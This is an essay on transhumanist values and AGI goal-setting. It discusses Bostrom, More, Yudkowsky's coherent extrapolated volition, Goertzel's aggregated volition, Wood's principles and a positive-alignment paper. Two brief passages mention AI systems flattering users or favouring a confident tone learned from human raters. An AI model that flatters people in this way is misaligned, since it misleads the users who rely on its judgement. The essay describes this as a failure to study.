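# Transhumanist Principles and AGI: Amplifying Human Capabilities or Imitating Human Intelligence

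## Transhumanist values and the two aims of machine intelligence

Transhumanism is the view that people should be able to use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, intellect and well-being. It grew out of secular humanism and shares its trust in reason and concern for individual lives. Unlike many humanists, transhumanists think that education and better institutions can improve people only so far, and that medicine, genetics, drugs, computers and brain implants could take them further. The biologist Julian Huxley suggested the name in 1957, but the organised movement came later. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which later took the name Humanity+.

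Transhumanists have long written about machine intelligence both as a tool for people and as a new kind of mind. A program that helps a doctor do her work better may share most of its code with one that does the work itself, but their builders would test them differently and judge their success by different results. Which aim transhumanists should prefer is less obvious than their talk of augmentation suggests.

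Enhancement, the movement's central practical idea, means a lasting increase in what a person can do or experience, rather than the treatment of an illness. Removing a cataract is treatment, while an implant that let the eye see infrared would be an enhancement. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Bostrom counts vaccination as an enhancement of the immune system, though most doctors would call it prevention.

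A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans, whether or not it began as a human. In an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) allowed for several origins: many small changes to a biological person, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, or a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence. An early draft of that *FAQ* defines a posthuman as a human successor, transformed and augmented until it is no longer merely human, but adds that posthumans could be completely synthetic. The addition fits awkwardly with the definition, because a synthetic mind was never a human being who could be transformed or augmented.

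### The founding documents

More wrote the first version of his principles in 1990, according to his chapter *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013). Version 3.0, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), bears most on machines. It lists seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. The fourth gives his view of what machines are for. He treats technology as an extension of human intellect and will, and expects people to evolve together with their machines and finally build the machines into themselves, in a "posthuman synthesis, amplifying our abilities and extending our freedom".

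Under this principle, More holds that good technology should amplify people's abilities and suit its users "rather than compelling us to conform to their workings". The second demand is easy to overlook, but it is stricter than the first. Suppose a hospital installs a diagnostic program that increases correct diagnoses, but doctors must spend half the day entering findings in the only format it accepts. The program amplifies the hospital's abilities but fails More's test because the doctors must adapt to it.

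The *Principles* treats machines mostly as means, and More lists intelligent software agents alongside meditation and memory drugs as ways for people to augment themselves. His preamble, however, calls humanity a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence. His 1990 definition, which he quotes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, similarly says that transhumanists seek to continue "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". He probably meant life that descends from individual people, since two of his seven principles concern individuals who decide for themselves how to change or whether to stay the same, but his wording does not require this.

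The second document, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), had 22 authors, including More and Bostrom. In a message of 8 April 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) introduced the text as the version that "will have to do for now". Several authors and organisations later revised it, and the board of Humanity+ adopted the current wording in March 2009. Three of its eight points matter most for machine intelligence.

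- Point 5 makes the reduction of existential risks an urgent priority, together with the preservation of life and health, the relief of grave suffering, and the improvement of human foresight and wisdom.
- Point 7 supports the well-being of all sentience, and the list of those it covers runs from humans and non-human animals to "any future artificial intellects".
- Point 8 favours wide personal choice over techniques of enhancement, such as aids to memory and concentration, life extension and cryonics (the freezing of the legally dead in the hope of later revival).

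Point 8 says that people should be free to choose whether to enhance themselves with technology. In his 1998 message, Bostrom recalled a stronger formula he used to give in conversation, that people "can and should" use technology to overcome their biological limits. A doctor who declines a memory implant acts within the freedom that Baily and colleagues defend, but on a literal reading of the older formula she is making a mistake. Artificial minds are named only in point 7, as beings whose welfare counts. More had listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that would speed up human transformation, but the *Declaration* never mentions it as a tool.

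*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects to More's description of transhumanism as, among other things, a study of the promises and dangers of new technologies. It argues that this self-description underplays transhumanists' faith that enhancement will do more good than harm, and that a researcher who concluded otherwise would be going against the ideology. The objection is partly fair. Baily and colleagues accept, in point 3, that misuse of technology could cost humanity most or all of what it values, and Bostrom has denied that transhumanists must be optimists about technology. But they treat the dangers as something to manage while pursuing enhancement, and neither he nor they describe a finding that would lead them to abandon that goal.

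### Bostrom's core value and its conditions

The third document is Bostrom's 2005 essay on transhumanist values. Unlike the other two, it has a structure. It starts with one core value, then sets out the conditions for realising it, and then a set of narrower values that follow from those.

For Bostrom, the core value is exploring the posthuman realm, the ways of living, thinking and feeling that lie outside human reach. He argues by analogy with chimpanzees, which lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendship. Human brains have similar limits, so the lives that humans can lead or even imagine are probably a small part of those that are possible. Some of the others may be extremely good, which gives people a reason to acquire the means of finding out.

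One objection is that nobody can value what nobody can understand. Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, on which something is a value for a person if and only if she would want to want it if she were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A person may therefore already hold values that she has not yet recognised, including some that only a posthuman could enjoy. This reply shows that posthuman goods *could* be goods by present human standards, but not that they are, and the unexplored ways of living presumably include some dreadful ones. Bostrom's conclusion is modest enough to withstand these points, since he recommends careful exploration in small steps.

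He then names three basic conditions.

Global security comes first, and he calls it nonnegotiable. It means avoiding existential catastrophe, which he defines as an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If that happened, there would be nobody left to explore, or no means of doing so.

The second condition is technological progress. Ageing, weak memory and a limited capacity for happiness are hard to change with existing tools. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include double-entry accounting and scientific peer review. He accepts productivity growth as a rough measure of progress, but notes that it leaves out fairness, ecological diversity and the quality of human relationships.

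The third condition, wide access, is that everybody should ideally have the chance to become posthuman. Bostrom's reasons for it include fairness, solidarity, the relief of suffering and self-interest, since wide access improves your own odds. Wide access also gives him reason to favor faster progress, because people die every day without having had the chance, and to reject any plan to replace existing people with better new ones.

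The conditions can conflict, since wide access is a reason to move quickly while global security may be a reason to delay. The narrower values ranked below them include individual choice about enhancement, better collective judgement, saving lives and concern for every sentient being. Bostrom insists on individual choice partly because the history of eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism made him wary of any central plan to improve people.

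### What counts as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do most cognitive tasks people can do. The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, but Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized it. In 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and a series of conferences then spread the term. People used it to distinguish such systems from narrow AI, meaning programs that behave intelligently in one setting and are useless outside it.

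*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of AGI can be neutral. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Whoever defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for instance, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which tracks the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, would ask a machine to walk into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. Other researchers leave out physical tasks, and the paper points out that this choice also ranks some human abilities above others.

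The choice matters to a transhumanist because, under OpenAI's definition or Nilsson's, a system scores well by doing a job in a person's place. A program that helped every doctor in a country catch twice as many early cancers, but could not run a clinic by itself, would score close to zero. Most AI benchmarks test one system working alone, a related bias that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call individualism. A laboratory guided by such tests will improve what its system can do alone and may never learn whether doctors do better with it.

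Some definitions of machine intelligence are more value-laden than others. A definition based on paid work explicitly favours paid work, while one that covers a broad range of mental tasks leaves more undecided, including the machine's purpose. The same difficulty arises with human intelligence. Critics of intelligence testing have long objected that standard tests ignore how disabled people function in social settings, and anyone who proposes to enhance a doctor's intellect must choose which of her abilities to count.

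### Amplifying a doctor and imitating one

Amplification means building a system that helps its users achieve more of what they choose. If a hospital doctor has to work out why a patient is short of breath, an amplifying system would read the scan and the medical record, suggest causes she has not considered, show her which findings support each one, and leave the tests and treatment to her and the patient. Its builders would compare the doctor's results with and without the system. They would also have to ask whether she and the patient were still pursuing their own aims, since a system that quietly steered them towards cheaper treatments might improve the hospital's accounts without amplifying either of them.

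Using the system does not yet enhance the doctor, because if someone unplugs it, she keeps only what she has learned from it. A drug that permanently sharpened her memory would enhance her. In More's "synthesis", using a tool also becomes enhancement, because the tool becomes part of the person.

Imitation means building a system to reproduce something human, and there are at least three things it might reproduce.

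The first is behaviour. Developers collect records of thousands of consultations and train a system to produce the question, test order or letter that a doctor would have produced next. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the classic test of such imitation in 1950. An examiner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the examiner cannot reliably tell which is which. By that standard, the system should miss what doctors miss, and recognising a rare disease that no doctor would have spotted would count against it, even though it would be good medicine.

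Builders can instead train a system to imitate human judgement. For example, they can show a panel of doctors pairs of possible diagnoses, ask which is better, and train the system to predict the panel's choices. The system learns which answers doctors approve of without having to behave like a doctor, so it can also grade answers that no doctor thought of. People often find it easier to recognise a good explanation than to come up with one, and where that is true, the system could help produce better diagnoses than the panel's own. It will also learn the panel's weaknesses. If the doctors tend to prefer a confident tone, the system will rate confident-sounding diagnoses more highly.

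A deeper kind of imitation models the brain itself. In whole brain emulation, builders would scan a particular doctor's brain and run a computer model of it, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The model would have her medical skill, along with everything else in her mind, without being trained on consultations. In the FAQ, Bostrom also describes a looser version, in which engineers learn the brain's general architecture and learning rules, run the same algorithms on a computer and let the system develop through experience, as an infant does. The result would resemble a human mind but would not be a copy of any particular person's.

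An emulation would probably have human motives as well as human skills. *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion of a later book by Bostrom, lists this as an attraction because developers could start with a being whose motives are acceptable and then make it smarter. Bostrom calls this method augmentation, which can be confusing because the emulated mind gains the abilities, not a person who uses it.

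Whether engineers must copy human thinking to match human results is an open empirical question. Rich Sutton, an AI researcher, holds that building human-like processes into machines satisfies researchers but tends to lose out to general methods that use more computing power. The cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield expects the study of human cognition to lead to more useful systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that both views raise the question of whom the resulting systems would be useful for.

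One system can both amplify human abilities and imitate human intelligence, because amplification is a purpose, while imitation concerns what the builders copy. For example, an assistant that suggests causes of breathlessness to a doctor has very likely learned from other doctors' past diagnoses.

### Why the documents do not settle the choice

On a first reading, the founding texts favour amplification. Max More wants tools that fit their users, and Baily and colleagues defend each person's choice of how to change. In the FAQ, Bostrom measures progress by how many people become better able to shape their lives according to their own deepest values. He also reports that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves, meaning that their intellects would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every field. Vita-More (1983) kept the emphasis on amplification when she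 revised *The Transhumanist Manifesto* in 2020, still calling augmentation of the human body and brain essential.

The same writers also allow for minds that were never human. Bostrom's posthumans may be synthetic, and his definition of existential catastrophe covers threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include artificial minds. In his 2005 essay, he also allows that people may prefer a future population of posthumans if it would lead more worthwhile lives, even if no one now alive becomes posthuman.

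Point 7 of the *Declaration*, which looks like the strongest commitment on this side, is conditional. It concerns minds to which technology "may give rise", and a duty to treat such minds well is not a reason to create them, just as parents' duties to their children do not oblige anyone to have children. Point 7 does, however, restrict amplification. If the doctor has her brain emulated and sets the copy to read scans all night so that she can sleep, she greatly amplifies what she can do, but the copy, if it is conscious, may not want the work. Point 8, which defends the choices of "individuals", might protect the copy, but the *Declaration* does not say whether an emulated doctor is an individual.

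The condition of wide access can also support either aim. Bostrom applied it to the chance to become posthuman, but the reasoning extends to more ordinary goods such as a diagnosis. In a well-staffed hospital, an amplifying system helps patients and leaves doctors in charge of their work. A district without doctors has no medical staff to amplify, and a system that imitates a competent doctor would give patients help they would otherwise wait years for. A transhumanist who cares about access could therefore support amplification in the hospital and imitation in the district, based on the same values.

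Bostrom's remark about artificial intelligence in the essay is no more decisive. He writes that AI, especially at or above the human level, could give an enormous boost to the quest for knowledge and wisdom. A system could do this either by helping the doctor reason better about her patient or by doing the reasoning itself and giving her the answer.

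## Turning transhumanist values into goals for AGI

An AGI's builders have to give it some goal, and transhumanism makes that goal unusually hard to choose. If Bostrom is right that the best ways of living lie beyond human reach, nobody can specify them for a machine, just as no chimpanzee could have listed chess or opera among the things worth having. The builders could choose goods that people already recognise, but a powerful AGI that pursued only those might prevent the exploration of the posthuman realm that transhumanists want.

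David Lewis's theory of value suggests a way round this problem. It holds that a person's values are what she would want to want if she were thinking clearly and fully acquainted with them. The doubled "want" separates values from cravings. A smoker wants a cigarette, but if on clear reflection she would rather be rid of the desire, smoking is not one of her values. The acquaintance condition allows a person's values to include things she has never experienced. If someone who has never heard a string quartet would want to love quartets once she knew what they were like, they are already among her values.

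If a person's values depend on what she would want under certain conditions, they are facts about her that someone else might discover even if she can't state them. Programmers could therefore use indirect specification, which means giving the AGI a method for finding out what people value instead of a list of values.

The case for extrapolated volition does not depend on posthumans. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the example of Ancient Greeks who build an AGI. If they had given it their own values as a fixed goal, they would have bound every later generation to those values, presumably including the acceptance of slavery. People today who wrote in "liberal democratic values" would run the same risk, because they would probably want to adjust their definition after a little more discussion. They also can't simply tell the machine to do what is right, because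 they need to give it a question that a computer can work on.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave a more mathematical argument against programming an AI with a list of values. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on "Friendly AI", his name for advanced AI that acts for human benefit. He imagined that everything people care about could be written as a sum, U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x), where x is a possible state of the world. Programmers who wrote ten commandments into a machine would at best transfer rough versions of the first ten terms. The machine would go wrong wherever its version of U1 differed from the real one, and it would give the other 235 terms no weight at all. If liberty were among those 235, the machine would sacrifice any amount of it for a slight gain in safety. Yudkowsky does not think human minds actually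 work this way, so the real mismatch would be worse.

### Fred, the diamond and everybody else

Yudkowsky's alternative is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better. He introduces it with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have asked for that box if he had known where the diamond was.

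If Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond, a helper who knows it is in box B and hands him box A has obeyed him without helping him. It is less clear what she should do instead. She could tell him where the diamond is, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he takes more care next time. These options differ greatly in how much they leave for Fred to decide.

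CEV extends the idea to everyone alive. The AI builds a model of each person and works out what that person would want after four changes:

- She knows more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- She thinks faster or better. Somebody planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler way.
- She is more the person she wishes she were.
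- She has "grown up farther together" with other people, so that the AI does not extrapolate somebody who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

In principle, the AI estimates how a mind's opinions would change if it gained new knowledge, spent a year thinking, or had another fifty years to mature.

Besides correcting errors of fact, the method takes into account a person's wish to be better. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will deepen over the years and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

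The AI must also estimate how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures, which he calls ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can predict it more precisely. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need long education and argument before you agreed, and at long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

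The AI looks for agreement only after this. It weighs how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons no one today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

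Yudkowsky's rules suggest how the AI would treat two individuals whose wishes still conflict, though he does not discuss such a case. Suppose that Fred, fully informed and at his best, would want every newborn to have a gene edit that doubles their memory, while his neighbour Ruth, equally informed and at her best, would want no one to alter children's minds until they can choose for themselves. Neither is confused or wrong about the facts. The AI can act on their shared wish for newborns to survive. It should not edit every child, because that would steer humanity into one narrow future over Ruth's clear opposition. Ruth's ban needs less support because it only prevents something, but it would also rule out a wide range of futures, and Fred's opposition could block it, in which case people would go on deciding for themselves. The LessWrong entry *coherent extrapolated volition* quotes a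 similar clarification from Yudkowsky that the AI should act only on the parts that cohere, and that where a person's wishes could settle in several ways, it should keep acceptable paths open and not choose among them.

Yudkowsky revised part of the scheme before he finished the essay. He decided that the rules about agreement and influence belonged to a later stage, and that the starting program should determine what humanity wants, including what should replace CEV. He feared that a strict demand for agreement would leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The revision also weakens Ruth's protection, because a large enough majority could rewrite the rules that kept Fred's plan from her children.

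If the AI finds people too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate what they want, it should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. The programmers may also appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it. If one definition of what people want fails, they may try another, up to about three in all. Yudkowsky counts this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three), and thinks that trying many more would amount to choosing an outcome they liked.

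CEV would require imitating human judgement on an enormous scale, though its purpose is closer to amplification. A model detailed enough to simulate fifty years of a person's growth might itself be conscious, and deleting it afterwards might be a serious wrong, especially in the view of transhumanists who care about the welfare of artificial minds. Yudkowsky hopes that cruder models would be enough, because an AI could predict a whole population more reliably than it could predict any one person. He admits that a ban on conscious models might bias the results.

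### What an AGI should leave for people to do

CEV is a method for discovering what people want, and Yudkowsky discouraged speculation about what it would find. He proposed charging members of a mailing list $10 for 48 hours of arguing about it. His later essay series *Fun Theory*, about the kind of life worth wanting, sets out what its summary calls "a concrete theory of transhuman values".

The LessWrong entry *fun theory* describes one complaint he meant to answer, that if superhumanly intelligent machines take care of every need, people will have no challenges left, and so no fun. A related worry is that greatly enhanced minds would find every challenge known today boring.

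He answers that a good future must contain the right kind of difficulty. In *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of the series, he compares life to a video game, which does not always improve when it is made easier. The aim should be to clear away "low-quality drudgery to make way for high-quality challenge", not to abolish work. Life should also keep supplying new experiences, preferably ones that teach people something, at a rate that matches how quickly they generalise. A person whose intellect is enhanced therefore needs a richer world to use it in, since someone who could grasp the principles of chess in three games would soon need something other than chess.

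According to Fun Theory, an AGI that kept everybody in constant pleasure would have failed, because people would have nothing to attempt or learn. So would an AGI that did every task better than people and took all of them over. A hospital doctor might gladly give it her paperwork, but she would lose something if it also took over the diagnostic puzzles that drew her to medicine. Her patient might benefit from the better diagnosis, though, and most people would put his health before her enjoyment. Fun Theory gives a reason to regret her loss, but not enough reason to stop the AGI from diagnosing patients.

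Self-direction was already part of the 2004 essay, where Yudkowsky listed self-reliance among the things he valued in humanity. He guessed that people would want CEV to give civilisation emergency first aid but not to do "humanity's work on our behalf". If people chose to keep living under CEV, he thought it should set a few background rules that anyone could learn and leave the details of individual lives alone. He also thought it should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning. Otherwise they might ask their extrapolated selves for answers instead of developing their own philosophies, until the extrapolated selves had no method to report except asking.

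That is a clever point about dependence, but people who disagreed with a decision would have no way to tell whether the AI was mistaken or had seen something they had missed.

### Joy, growth, choice and a blend of outlooks

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, was willing to name the values, provided they were broad enough to apply beyond human life. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) reached his list by starting with one value and correcting its flaws.

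He began with happiness, but an AGI that maximised happiness alone might produce a universe consisting of one permanent wave of ecstasy, with no intelligence or individual life. So he added growth, which he defined broadly as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. That rules out unchanging bliss but gives the AGI a reason to replace human beings, who are far from maximally happy and are, he wrote, "basically begging to be transcended". He then added choice, so that sentient beings would be free to choose their own destiny, including unhappiness or stagnation. He called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

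Happiness, growth and choice can conflict, so someone has to weight them, and choice is not an absolute right. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. This is a serious weakness, because he introduced choice on the grounds that happiness and growth alone gave people too little protection. If a posthuman wanted to build on the site of a village, and would be happier and more creative there than the villagers, the rule would favour the posthuman.

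Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel (2010) wanted to draw goals from people's own values. But in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he objected to the extrapolation in CEV by rewriting the story of Fred and Steve. Fred now decides to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. The AI looks into his mind, finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, predicts that a wiser Fred would be disgusted, and concludes that the marriage is not part of his volition. The reasoning is the same as in the murder case, yet few people would want a machine to act on it. Goertzel says that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way.

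The marriage story shows how much of the murder example's appeal comes from the wish to protect Steve. Most people would want to stop Fred from killing him, whatever Fred's better self thought. Yudkowsky can reply with his own rule that everyday helpers should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. But he does not apply that rule to a superintelligence, because he thinks different powers call for different precautions.

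Goertzel's replacement, coherent aggregated volition, starts from what people want and believe now. He groups goals with beliefs because the meaning of a goal often depends on beliefs about the world. The AI searches for a combined set of goals and beliefs that scores well on four measures:

- its logical consistency;
- its compactness, or how briefly a computer could represent it;
- its average similarity to the sets that people hold;
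- the evidence for the beliefs in it.

Most of the difficulty is in details such as how to average the similarities. Goertzel mentions that one could take a "p'th-power average", which means raising each score to the power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. Suppose that proposal X scores 0.9 with half the population and 0.1 with the other half, while proposal Y scores 0.5 with everyone. The ordinary average, p = 1, gives a tie. With p = 2, X wins by 0.64 to 0.5. With p = –1, Y wins by 0.5 to 0.18. The choice of p looks technical, but it decides whether humanity gets a compromise or a programme that half of it strongly opposes.

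Goertzel sees the many settings as an advantage, because different groups could use the method to argue for different results. He suspects CEV would have just as many if anyone specified it as precisely. That seems likely, since Yudkowsky's AI would also need numbers for how far to extrapolate and how heavily to discount distant wishes.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) later renamed the idea coherent *blended* volition because readers kept mistaking it for a plain average. A blend combines the essential parts of each outlook into a new whole, and it succeeds only if the participants agree that it keeps enough of their own view. They would have people do most of this work, following a negotiation method in which opponents imagine possible futures together in great detail. Goertzel and Pitt credit this method with helping South Africa end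 apartheid peacefully. They think technology to support such conversations would be much easier to build than a program that could perform CEV.

The blend would still be hard to build. Negotiators can spend days in a room together, but Goertzel and Pitt concede that people online tend to gather with others who share their views and to discuss things in very short messages. They suggest that an AGI could help by moderating debates, summarising positions and choosing participants who disagree. But an AGI with those powers would have a good deal of influence over the blend, and they wanted humans to keep that influence.

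### Wood's rules for builders

David Wood, a British futurist, shifted attention from the machine's goal to the people who make it. His Singularity Principles (2022) are named after the technological singularity, a predicted point when machines drive technical change faster than people can follow. According to Transpolitica's *The Principles in depth*, the principles cover four areas: how to analyse a technology's goals and likely outcomes, what characteristics a technical solution should have, how to develop technology responsibly, and how the principles themselves should evolve and gain force.

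The concern with enforcement fills a gap in the other proposals, since neither CEV nor Voluntary Joyous Growth gives a company a motive to adopt it. Ed Porter, a commenter on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, observed that such schemes would have little effect unless the people who build and deploy AGI decided that using them was in their interest. Wood at least treats this as part of the problem, and Transpolitica says the principles should not be mere wishful thinking.

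However, rules for builders cannot entirely replace a goal. Wood's stated purpose is to make outcomes "profoundly positive for humanity", and somebody still has to judge what is positive. A laboratory could analyse outcomes, test its product and submit to every required check, and still have to decide whether its AGI should follow people's present wishes or their extrapolated ones. The principles are therefore better seen as supplementing CEV or Goertzel's values than as competing with them. They would be especially useful if the laboratory chose badly, since following them might reveal the mistake before the machine acted on it.

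### Whose wishes count

CEV starts from every living person and gives the programmers no extra say. Yudkowsky defends this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt someone else's values would be useless. The best advice they might accept is to distrust their present opinions, extrapolate what they would think if they were wiser, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky says he should follow the same advice, since he cannot be sure which of his own convictions are wrong.

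The method counts animals and artificial minds only so far as people care about them. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. This is awkward for transhumanists, because the *Declaration* supports the well-being of all sentience.

Some people could fare badly too. Yudkowsky considers that only 20% of people might care about fairness when extrapolated. The other 80% might then allow anyone with a computer to create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm those voters. They might also vote to exclude the 20%. He declines to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the starting program, because he says he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and would be taking the decision away from humanity. The Last Judge could still refuse the result.

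Yudkowsky's modesty is consistent, but his starting point is still not neutral. Beginning with humans alone already settles one of the largest questions, and he concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

Voluntary Joyous Growth is more inclusive in principle, because it counts the happiness and choices of all sentient beings, whereas Goertzel's aggregation method covers only the population its users choose to include. Porter also noted that a desire that matters greatly to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker desire of the majority, but the four measures do not include strength of feeling. A blend made through discussion would probably capture this strength better, but only for those who took part, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that few citizens have the time or the wish to follow policy closely.

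Wood's four areas do not specify an electorate. Much would depend on who analysed the outcomes and who had the power to enforce the rules.

### Whether idealised wishes converge

Lewis's theory defines what is a value *for a person* and does not require people's values to converge. Two people with perfect acquaintance and clear minds could still want to want different things. A single AGI that acts for everybody needs more agreement than the theory requires.

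Yudkowsky expects some agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. People often disagree because they have different facts, have reasoned badly or are acting on impulses they would prefer not to have, and extrapolation would reduce all of these. He also suggests that any hatred between groups such as Israelis and Palestinians would cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would reinforce each other.

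The last point is weaker than it looks, because two people who love everyone can still disagree about what would be good for other people. Fred and Ruth both want the best for the newborn children, but they disagree about whether that includes an edited memory.

Goertzel and Pitt see no strong basis for expecting humanity's extrapolated wishes to converge. They argue that people of similar intelligence differ in their ethics partly because they had different childhoods and went through their formative experiences in a different order. Even if the wishes did converge, the result might not reflect human needs in a way that any human could understand.

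The difficulty can also arise with a single person. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* describes many possible future versions of a person called Fred, depending on what happens to him and on small changes in his mind. The AI could average them, but different kinds of average may give different answers. Goertzel had also seen something similar in experiments with a program for probabilistic reasoning. He gave it an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired the set step by step, each time replacing one belief with another that fitted better with the rest. Sometimes the program ended very far from where it had started, even though a consistent set existed close to the original. He said that this was not the same as CEV, and human reflection is different from repairing a list of beliefs. Still, the experiments show that a series of sensible corrections can take a mind further from its original beliefs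 than consistency requires.

Yudkowsky replies that a lack of convergence would not make CEV dangerous, because one possible output is "humanity wants nothing coherent", in which case the AI would do little or nothing. This is a good reply to the fear of a machine that forces agreement on people, but it may disappoint transhumanists. Nearly everyone would agree that nobody should turn the solar system into paperclips, so CEV could well support Bostrom's first condition, global security. But people's well-informed wishes might still differ on whether to explore the posthuman realm, and how. CEV might therefore protect the opportunity to explore it without helping people do so.

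The other proposals need less agreement but still have problems without it. Goertzel's aggregation always returns the highest-scoring set, even if it suits hardly anyone. Blending may fail if the participants reject the result. Wood's principles can work among people who disagree about the good life, provided they agree on checks and on someone to enforce them.

### Whether the enhanced are good witnesses

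Suppose the hospital doctor gets an implant that greatly improves her memory and reasoning, and a year later she says she is glad. Transhumanists would cite her testimony in support of their view, because she has lived both with and without the implant and so has the kind of acquaintance that Lewis's theory requires.

Lewis's conditions improve what she knows and how clearly she thinks, but an implant might also change what she wants. If it made her easier to please, she would be glad whatever else it had done to her, and her approval would itself be a side effect of the implant.

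Yudkowsky faces the same problem when he asks the AI to find out what wiser people would want. You cannot define wisdom as whatever you would call wise if you were wiser, but you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, let that slightly altered self choose the next definition, and track how far you have moved from where you began. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from its foothills, because the extrapolation has to start from the person you are now. By this reasoning, the doctor's approval counts for more if her earlier self would have accepted each step that led to it. Even then, her approval is weaker evidence than one might hope, because a long series of acceptable steps can lead to a dreadful outcome.

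His caution about distant selves helps here, since he would give more weight to their warnings than to their recommendations. If the doctor came to regret the implant, other doctors would have a strong reason to wait, but her enthusiasm would only be a reason to look more closely.

The doctor chose the implant and lived through the change, so no machine has taken her growth away from her. Goertzel's complaint about Fred and Susie applies much more strongly to an AGI that predicts she would be glad of the implant and installs it without asking. Even sincere thanks from her afterward would not show that the AGI had been right to install it.

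The contentment of doctors who refuse implants is hardly better evidence. They judge their lives with the minds whose limits are in dispute, and they have not tried the alternative. Evidence that both sides can check would be more useful, such as whether a doctor with an implant makes better diagnoses and keeps her friends. It would help even more if the implant were reversible. If she switched it off for a month and then, with her old mind, chose to switch it on again, her approval could not come entirely from the device. This is a practical reason to explore in small steps, as Bostrom suggests, but the test fails for enhancements that nobody can undo or that the unenhanced mind cannot remember properly.

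### Positive alignment without transhumanist premises

A more recent proposal shares much of this ambition but does not assume that people should exceed human limits. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), whose 16 authors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, defines its subject as AI that actively supports human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. Alignment is the effort to make AI act as people intend, and the paper compares most existing work on it to a psychology that studies only mental illness. This work teaches models what to avoid, and the paper credits it with raising the rate at which models refuse harmful requests from almost zero to more than 97%. But a model that refuses every harmful request can still flatter its users or waste their time.

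Proponents of positive alignment picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape. Failures such as manipulation and flattery are basins it may roll into, and safety rules are hills that keep it out. Beyond the hills lies a wide plain of behaviour that is merely safe. Positive alignment would add basins on the far side of the plain, where the model settles into patterns that help people live well.

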